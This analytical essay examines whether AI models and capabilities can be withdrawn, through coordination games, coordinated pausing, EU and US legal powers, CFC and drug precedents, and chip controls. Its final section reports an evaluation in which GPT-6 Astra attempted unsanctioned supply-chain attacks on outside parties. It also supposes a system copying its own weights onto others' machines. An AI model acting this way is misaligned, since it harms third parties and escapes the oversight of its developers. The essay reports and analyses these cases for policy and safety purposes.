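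Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's exception therefore seems to apply whenever a rival is close, even if that rival is careful, whereas OpenAI's applies when a rival is careless.

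Marginal risk also affects how urgently Anthropic would respond to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposed scale scores a jailbreak on "capability gain" (how much it adds to what attackers can already do), how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. A jailbreak that gave attackers something new in April might score low on capability gain by December if a downloadable model could do the same by then.

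### Five providers who each make no difference

Suppose five providers each have a fifth of the market and enough capacity to serve all the others' users. Together, their models cause 100 units of harm a year. If one provider withdraws its model, its users move to the other four and the harm stays at 100. It's still 100 after three more withdraw, and only the last withdrawal reduces it, to zero.

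While the others stay, each provider is right that withdrawing would prevent nothing. Yet the five of them together could prevent everything.

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a similar case, in which two people shoot the same victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither does anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He attributes the harm to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the example of the providers, that group is all five of them, but not a company that never offered such a model.

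A provider that counts a fifth of the harm as its share, and so values withdrawing at 20 units, might take a useful model away from hospitals or security teams and prevent no harm at all. Parfit rejects this way of counting with an example. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. If you count a quarter of the miners as your share, joining the rescue seems to save 25 lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive whether or not you join, so joining would save no one and leave the other ten to die.

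Parfit's principle about joining a group effort applies when each member believes that enough of the others will take part. A provider that knows the other four will stay has no duty under this principle to withdraw alone. But "it would make no difference" isn't a complete defence, especially from a company that has never tried to find out whether the others would join. A provider could offer to withdraw if the others do, or support a rule that binds all of them.

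The providers also differ from the shooters in that they sell something useful. Under the argument from sets of acts, they therefore act wrongly only if their models together do more harm than good.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when two developers could both withdraw voluntarily. Each can withdraw its model or stay on the market. A developer that withdraws loses 2. A developer that stays while its rival withdraws gains 4 from the rival's customers. If either stays, the capability remains available and each developer suffers harm $h$, perhaps through attacks on its own systems or a public backlash against the industry. One developer's results are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

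| | Rival withdraws | Rival stays |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | −2 | −2 − *h* |
| Stay | 4 − *h* | −*h* |

If the rival stays, withdrawing is always worse by 2, because the developer pays the cost and suffers the harm anyway. If the rival withdraws, staying is better when

$$4 - h > -2, \quad \text{that is, when } h < 6$$

Suppose $h = 5$. If its rival withdraws, a developer gets −1 by staying and −2 by withdrawing. If the rival stays, the developer gets −5 by staying and −7 by withdrawing. Staying is better in both cases, so both developers stay and get −5 each, although both would prefer the −2 they'd each get if both withdrew. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to withdraw isn't enough, because each developer does better by breaking it.

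At $h = 8$, a developer whose rival withdraws gets −4 by staying and −2 by withdrawing, so neither now has a reason to break a joint withdrawal. Both staying is also stable, because a developer that withdraws alone gets −10 instead of −8. The developers can therefore withdraw together without anyone punishing those that stay, as long as each trusts the other to withdraw.

How much trust is enough? If a developer thinks its rival will withdraw with probability $p$, withdrawing has the better average result when

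$$p(h - 4) > 2$$

At $h = 8$, a developer should withdraw only if the probability that its rival will too is above one half, and at $h = 12$, above one quarter. Withdrawal is harder to justify when there are more developers. Suppose there are five, and staying brings the extra 4 only if all the others withdraw. At $h = 8$, a developer should then withdraw only if there is a better than even chance that all four rivals will. If their decisions are independent, each rival has to be about 84 per cent likely to withdraw, since 0.84⁴ is roughly one half.

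The turning point of 6 is the cost of withdrawing plus the gain from staying alone, so it moves if either amount changes. At $h = 5$, a fine of more than 2 for staying would make withdrawal the better choice whatever the rival did.

The game includes only the harm that developers suffer themselves, so a cyberattack that costs hospitals a billion dollars adds little to $h$ if the developer pays none of it. Legal liability would make developers account for some of that harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, in a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability alone would give companies strong enough incentives.

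Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's reasons against pausing have different implications in the game. He worries that authoritarian states would build AI first, but this worry is about a rival that stays, so it might disappear if all the relevant parties stopped. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely, which would count against even a joint pause. In the game, that amounts to saying that $h$ is below 2.

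### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a way for developers to stop together. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Experts study the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
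5. Developers resume work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step requires rivals to stop as well, so they can't use the pause to take customers or catch up, as they could if one company paused alone. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme around research and development, but developers could use the same steps to withdraw models already on sale.

They describe four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause.

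| Version | Why developers pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Pausing agreement | They have agreed to pause under certain conditions | The agreement may break competition law |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and they have agreed to pause if any model fails | The developers still need an agreement, so the legal problem may remain |
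| Pausing requirements | The law requires tests, and a pause if a model fails | A government has to pass and enforce the law |

In the game, public pressure might be enough when the harm is above 6 and the developers mostly trust each other. Below 6, they need penalties for not withdrawing. An agreement could include penalties, but a court is unlikely to enforce an illegal agreement.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint withdrawal because rivals would be agreeing to sell less. European Union rules specifically prohibit agreements that limit production or technical development, with exceptions for some that benefit consumers. In the United States, a good safety reason may not be enough. A professional society of engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence in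 1978. AI companies could point out that a temporary pause after a failed test is much narrower than a ban on price competition, but they would still be taking a legal risk.

The suspicion has some basis, since established companies could use safety as an excuse to restrict competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, raises a similar objection to Amodei's proposals for legislation, arguing that such rules would let the leading companies shut others out. Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at the frontier, which answers part of this objection, but a smaller company that caught up would still have to follow rules its rivals had helped to shape.

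Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. It also proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. This could raise $p$ in the game, because rivals would no longer have to rely on each other's word.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

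Both companies held back models in the autumn of 2026 without any agreement between them. They were withholding these models rather than withdrawing them, because the models had not been released. No customer had built anything on them, and both companies could keep selling their existing products.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was still holding the model back on 18 November (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

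The marginal-risk argument does little to justify keeping a model available if the model causes harm on its own. The *Preparedness Framework* separates this kind of harm from harm by a malicious user. A criminal who can't use GPT-6.1 Astra can turn to another model, so withholding it may not prevent the attack. But if GPT-6.1 Astra itself does things nobody asked for, the existence of an equally skilled rival doesn't make those actions any less harmful.

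OpenAI withheld a model whose behaviour it didn't trust, but it was willing to sell the underlying capability, a very dangerous one, to selected customers. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, to a small, vetted group of them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

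On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was pausing general releases of new frontier models (Scripps News) until it had better ways to detect and prevent misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes this more narrowly, as putting off the release of some models. Separately, the company announced that it had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

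Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work such as security and alignment, and planned to move over a hundred more. While it waited, it also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, Business Today reports. Smaller research projects continued. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

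A six-week pause in pretraining may be a considerable sacrifice for Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the pause would use up about half of it. Anthropic paused even though version 3.0 of its policy wouldn't have required a delay with rivals so close.

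The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because it covers one day's trading in a company that had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and other news may have moved the price. But if customers or investors do reward caution, a developer loses less by holding a model back than the game assumes.

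Google, which hadn't promised to wait for anyone, kept releasing models throughout this period. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. All four came after OpenAI announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show how Google would respond to a public pause by two of its main rivals.

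Amodei argues that companies can influence one another by example. He tells new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, a company that withdraws a model may achieve more than one would predict from the diversion ratio, because others might follow. In the best recent example, OpenAI committed to outside evaluators after Anthropic did. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product, and Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised.

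Amodei doesn't expect setting an example to be enough. According to Diario TI, he wants compliance to be compulsory because a single company that refuses could endanger the public.

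## What would it take to withdraw a capability from every provider?

Withdrawing a capability takes every provider, so a single refusal is enough to keep it available. Suppose ten providers offer the capability, each complies with a request to stop with probability 0.9, and they all decide independently. The probability that at least one of them stays is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The request therefore fails about two times in three, even though each provider is very likely to comply. Each provider would need about a 99 per cent chance of complying to bring the chance of failure down to 10 per cent.

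### What changes the odds

Providers rarely decide independently, and a common order can help a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that governments agree on an order that binds all ten, and that without one each provider complies with probability 0.8. Each provider still complies 90 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one stays falls to

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.45$$

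On average, one provider stays in both cases. The common order makes it more likely that every provider withdraws, but when governments fail to agree, an average of two stay.

An order also has to bind every provider. If seven providers must obey and the other three each comply with probability two thirds, average compliance is again 90 per cent, but the chance that at least one keeps offering the capability rises to 70 per cent. Pressing the seven harder would not lower that chance, because it depends only on the three that can refuse.

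One remaining provider may not be able to serve everybody. If each of the ten providers handled a tenth of all use, nine withdrew the capability, and the last had enough chips for two and a half times its old traffic, total use would fall by 75 per cent. That provider would probably raise its prices, though, and a criminal who expects a large ransom can pay more than a student can.

If only three of the ten providers have a model that reaches the chosen quality threshold, the chance that at least one of those models stays available is 27 per cent. A capability is therefore easier to withdraw while it is new and only the best models have it.

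None of this helps much with published weights. If a thousand people hold private copies and each deletes theirs with probability 0.99, the chance that they all do is about one in 23,000.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, explicitly allows the Commission to request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The EU's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

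The Commission could use Article 93 against ten providers, but it would have to send each one a separate request and explain why that request was necessary. A provider could also leave the European market and keep selling the model elsewhere.

The United States has no equivalent statute, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

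Mayer Brown doubts that either ground fits easily. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked the power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A court could therefore decide that the department can't restrict hosted models this way, and a wider order on the same grounds would have the same weakness.

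Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the government was controlling the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. In practice, the government controlled two named products and left Opus 4.8 on sale, although that model could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic objected to the order, saying that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That objection could also be read as a description of what a consistent order would involve. If the flaws described in Amazon's report were the reason to act, the government would have had to act against every model that could find them.

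### Rules for a whole class of models

Governments have also written rules that cover whole classes of models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An operation count is easier to check than a capability, but it's a rough substitute because better algorithms let a smaller training run produce the same capability.

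The closest thing to a capability ban is two new prohibitions in the AI Act, which apply from 2 December 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that they cover systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They name no company or model. A provider breaks the rules if such output is the system's purpose, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse.

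A general-purpose image model can therefore stay on the market with the capability intact if it has reasonable safeguards. This makes the ban workable, but the ban only regulates how providers offer the capability and doesn't remove it. The ban also applies only within the EU. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

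### What an order against a capability would have to specify

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a general control once it has identified the "technical parameters" that concern it. Those parameters would be hard to choose for the ability to find and exploit software flaws. The July 2026 British and American test, in which models tried to turn 41 known Chrome flaws into working attacks, shows how much an order would have to specify.

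1. **The pass mark.** The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack for about 20 flaws and Kimi K3 for none. A limit of one flaw would cover the American models only, while a limit on less serious attacks might cover Kimi K3 as well.
2. **The test conditions.** An order that measured models with their safeguards on might cover none of them. The number of attempts and the tools available to the model would also matter.
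3. **The parties.** The order could bind developers, cloud companies, resellers, owners of private copies or all of these.
4. **The action.** Ending access, retraining the model and blocking certain requests are different duties with different costs.
5. **The exemptions.** Security teams would ask to keep the capability, as they did in June. Each approved user is another place from which it could leak.
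6. **The tester.** Somebody has to test new models, and test old ones again when people find better ways to use them.

The pass mark and the test conditions cause the most trouble, because a small change to either could determine whether the order covers a company. Companies would lobby over both, and a developer could train its model to score just below the pass mark. Naming a model avoids these problems, which may be one reason governments have preferred it.

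### Drugs, refrigerants and gene splicing

Companies, states and scientists have tried to remove other technologies from use, with varying success, so withdrawing a capability may be more feasible than all this can make it seem.

COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that relieve arthritis pain with less stomach damage than older drugs, are the closest precedent for withdrawing single models. Merck withdrew rofecoxib (Vioxx) on 30 September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Pfizer withdrew valdecoxib (Bextra) in April 2005 at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration, partly because it could also cause rare but life-threatening skin reactions. Pfizer's celecoxib (Celebrex) stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The agency's advisers had voted 31 to 1 to keep celecoxib and 17 to 13 to keep valdecoxib.

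Two of the three drugs left the market, but patients could still get the same type of treatment from the third, celecoxib. In January 2005 the consumer group Public Citizen had petitioned the agency to withdraw both remaining drugs, but the agency judged each one on its own risks and benefits. Keeping celecoxib looks reasonable in hindsight, since a trial of about 24,000 patients found in 2016 that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. The case shows that product-by-product withdrawal can work well, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone could have withdrawn all three drugs against their makers' wishes.

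Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are an example of a product that every producer was made to withdraw. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century. They later agreed to a full ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

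Some producers broke the ban. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported that emissions of the chemical had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply by 2019, after the discovery became public and China took action against illegal producers. The breach added about 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year for several years. The phase-out still succeeded, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, and the breach was small compared with the emissions that the ban had ended. A breach as small as one illicit copy of a dangerous AI model could do much more harm relative to its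 size.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA was much quicker. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or spread genes from tumour-causing viruses. Researchers seem to have kept to the request, although nobody could punish them for ignoring it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

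This moratorium is an encouraging example of voluntary restraint, but it lasted only about seven months, and regulated use followed. The scientists were delaying experiments that few people knew how to do, and they had hardly any customers to lose. Genentech, the first big company to commercialise the technique, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium ended.

### How AI compares

These cases suggest four conditions that make removal easier.

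| Condition | CFCs | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Finding software flaws with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A limited number of chemical companies | A small group of specialised laboratories | Few developers of the best models, but many hosts and holders of weaker ones |
| Detectable breaches | Air samples revealed them, after several years | Researchers knew one another and published their results | A provider's own records may show them, but a private copy leaves little outside evidence |
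| Acceptable substitutes | Other refrigerants and propellants | Scientists could wait or do other experiments | Older security tools and human experts, who find fewer flaws |
| Agreement among states | Eventually universal | Scientists acted before governments did | No binding agreement |

Safe substitutes are particularly hard to find for AI. A chlorine-free refrigerant can replace one that contains chlorine because refrigerator owners only need it to cool. But a security team needs a model that finds flaws, and any substitute good enough for the team would also be useful to attackers. Restricting access to approved defenders avoids this problem, but then the capability hasn't been withdrawn from everyone.

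The condition that there be few producers may hold for a while for the most capable models. It also weakens faster than the other conditions, because open models have been trailing the best closed ones by months. Rich countries took more than eight years from signing the Montreal Protocol to ending production of CFCs. If withdrawing one AI capability took that long, many more companies would probably have it before the process ended.

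Calling withdrawal "near-impossible" seems too strong in general, but about right for a useful software skill that models with published weights already have. If only two or three hosted models have the skill, withdrawal is possible provided the governments concerned agree and act quickly.

### Controlling the chips

One way to recreate these conditions is to control the computing power that AI needs. Software is easy to copy, but advanced chips are expensive physical objects that a few companies make. Training the largest models takes many thousands of these chips, in data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide.

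In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher propose that countries build an "Off Switch" for AI, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They want it ready before anyone decides to use it. They also favour eventually using it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The Halt would last until researchers have good reason to believe that work can resume safely, which might take decades.

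Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that believes building AI much more capable than people would likely lead to human extinction. Their case for the Off Switch is easier to accept than their case for the Halt. Someone who doubts the extinction argument might still want governments to be able to stop a system that helps terrorists.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to put it in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The coalition would also ban research that could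 lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

On Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the permitted amount of training and GPT-5 about 66 times. The limit would therefore stop companies from training successors to today's best models. An unregistered cluster just below the chip limit would not get far either. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them running for a year manage

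$$16 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{23}$$

Reaching 10²⁴ would take such a cluster about five years.

But the draft is meant to prevent new capabilities. People could keep using current models, so it wouldn't withdraw the capabilities those models already have. A server with eight H100s can just about hold Kimi K2 Thinking, and a group could run two such servers without registering them. Withdrawing an existing capability would require much more intrusive controls, including checks on which models people run and probably a much lower chip limit.

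### The case against a halt

Verification is the most immediate difficulty. Inspectors would have to find chips that companies had already sold, including smuggled ones, and confirm that nobody was secretly using registered chips to train a prohibited model. Large data centres are easier to find than small ones, but Barnett and Scher list basic research questions as open, including how governments can monitor the computing power they know about and how much of it they need to monitor.

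Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. If they cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year, then in less than four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match GPT-5's training. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this. The ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop ideas on ordinary computers. Governments would also have to police what scientists study. They could instead lower the limit each year, but that would bring more and more ordinary computing under supervision.

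This raises a worry about concentrated power, because whoever can stop AI everywhere can also decide who gets to continue, and might misuse the surveillance needed to enforce the decision. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful and lasting political order as medium under their plan, medium under the current approach of light regulation, and high under a race led by the US government. These ratings are their own judgements, but they show that supporters of a halt can accept the danger and still think the alternatives are no better.

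A halt would also delay useful products, including tools that repair the flaws attackers exploit. Barnett and Scher count slower benefits as a drawback of their plan. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who agrees with them that catastrophe is the default outcome will accept a delay of decades, but someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent may prefer narrower controls. The draft treaty acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

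### Preparing for a capability to spread

If governments can't stop a capability from spreading, they can try to make it less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, and defines it as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, whereas withdrawal changes who has the capability.

Bernardi and colleagues propose three kinds of measure. For AI that can break into hospital computers, a government could avoid harmful use by making attackers easier to identify and prosecute. Hospitals could defend themselves by repairing flaws before anyone exploits them. After a successful attack, they could remedy the damage by using backups and spare equipment to get the wards working again. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeatedly identify risks, develop responses and put them into practice.

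Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to keep a capability scarce for good would require ever more intrusive controls as training gets cheaper. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the lag before a capability becomes widely available. The leading developers' results show everyone else what is coming, and society can use the buffer to prepare.

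Pilz and colleagues describe how developers with the best models can use this time to turn them into defensive tools and find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Project Glasswing did roughly this when it gave selected companies a Mythos model in April 2026. If open models trail by seven months in cyber skills, the buffer for that model would have run out around November 2026, but if they trail by nine, it would last until January 2027.

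This view and Barnett and Scher's differ mainly on whether defence can keep up. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues share this concern and want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities early. Adaptation is more hopeful for software, because a patch can protect every computer that installs it, whereas a vaccine takes longer to develop and has to reach people one at a time.

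### The patches of November 2026

Adaptation has been difficult even with software. By November 2026, companies were receiving far more security patches than they could easily test. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, citing CNBC).

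Then several important systems failed within days of one another. Microsoft's email stopped working, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the country on Friday, 13 November. JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down on Monday. Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified internal network had outages on Tuesday.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there was no sign of a cyberattack. Price and Claman (2026) report in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* that he blamed the outages, including the NSA's, on patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Warner said that AI was finding flaws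 so quickly that companies and agencies had to patch many systems at once.

The organisations' own explanations vary in how well they fit this account. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that the NSA cited "scheduled routine maintenance", JPMorgan an internal software bug and Apple an unspecified internal update. None of the three mentioned a security patch. But Forlini cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. Microsoft described an existing defect that appeared under heavy load. The aviation agency blamed a data overload and a newly installed router, and four days later the Transportation Secretary said the root cause still wasn't clear.

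Clayton told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the failures were related, and the head of the main national bank regulator called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident". The patching explanation could still hold if each organisation made its own mistake under the same pressure. Outside experts were less sure. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a single cause very unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, suspected a shared supplier, update or other dependency.

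The link to patching seems strongest for the NSA, because Clayton and Warner's office both drew it, and the agency reportedly did too. The banks' chief executives reportedly accepted it, although JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. There is little evidence for it in the Microsoft and grounded-flight cases. Most of the public evidence is statements by officials and companies with reasons to reassure people, and no detailed technical investigation had appeared by 19 November.

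A longer buffer might not have prevented such failures. Suppose a bank can properly test 50 patches a week but 60 arrive. Its backlog grows by ten a week, so after six months it has 260 untested patches and must either install them without full testing or leave the flaws open. More time helps only if the bank can test faster or the number of new flaws falls. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, who told Forlini that the disruption was like closing a bridge to repair a crack, expects the number of new flaws to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems in their software.

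Companies could reduce the pressure by choosing which flaws to fix first. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4 per cent, according to the security company VulnCheck. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and publishing a patch can help attackers. Google warned in November that they were using AI to examine software updates, identify the flaw each one repaired and build an attack for it without human help. A bank that takes three weeks to test a patch may therefore be exposed for most of that time.

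The same month, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses language models to automate break-ins. Criminals and government-aligned hackers had been using it since at least August, the Los Angeles Times reports. Because anyone can copy the program, no company could withdraw it from everyone using it, and their targets had to keep patching their systems.

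## Which kind of withdrawal corrects a misaligned system?

Withdrawing a misaligned model can prevent harm even if rivals offer the same capabilities, as long as their models don't share its fault. In three other situations, withdrawing that one model isn't enough.

| Situation | What ending access to one model achieves | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Only this model has the fault | Ends the faulty behaviour, if the developer's own staff stop using the model too | A substitute that somebody has tested for the same fault |
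| The substitutes share the fault | Moves most of the faulty behaviour to other models | Limits on every affected model until its developer repairs it |
| Copies are beyond the developer's reach | Stops only the copies the developer controls | Finding the other copies, cutting their network access or protecting their likely targets |
| People misuse a model that does as they ask | Sends determined misusers to other providers | Capability withdrawal or better defences |

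The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 belongs in the last row, since nobody claimed the model had attacked anyone on its own. An obedient model is a good replacement for a misaligned one, but it does nothing to prevent misuse.

When a developer can't reach the copies of a faulty model, stopping them depends largely on who has them. A company that downloaded the model can at least switch off its own copy. But if a system had copied its own weights onto other people's machines, there might be no cooperative owner to switch it off, and its developer could do little except tell others what to look for.

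### How much faulty behaviour a withdrawal removes

Suppose customers give a model $N$ tasks and it misbehaves in a fraction $f$ of them. That makes $Nf$ faulty tasks. The developer withdraws the model, and a fraction $d$ of the tasks (the diversion ratio) moves to substitutes whose fault rate is $r$ times as high. The substitutes then produce $dN \times rf$ faulty tasks, so the withdrawal removes this share of the original ones:

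$$\frac{Nf - dNrf}{Nf} = 1 - dr$$

| Substitutes' fault rate compared with the withdrawn model (*r*) | Cut in faulty use if 90% of tasks move | Cut if 50% move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −35% (an increase) | 25% |

When $r$ is 1, the only gain comes from people who stop using AI for the task. Withdrawal makes things worse when $r$ is above $1/d$. If 90 per cent of tasks move to substitutes, this happens once the substitutes are about 11 per cent more likely to misbehave than the model they replace.

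If users spread over several substitutes, $r$ is an average weighted by how many tasks each one receives, so a bad substitute can matter a lot even if few people choose it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its possible replacements

AISI, the UK's testing institute, has published fault rates that one can put into this formula. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. The instructions listed the computers the model was allowed to attack, but the model also appeared to have internet access, seemingly by accident. In reality, another AI model, Claude Opus 5, simulated all the computers and people involved, so no attack could reach anyone real.

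The testers examined whether a model would attack outsiders to complete its exercise. The most serious outcome was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the model tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source software. This happened in 29.2 per cent of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

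If OpenAI had withdrawn Astra and 90 per cent of its users had moved to Sol,

$$r = \frac{6.3}{29.2} \approx 0.22, \qquad 1 - 0.9 \times 0.22 \approx 0.81$$

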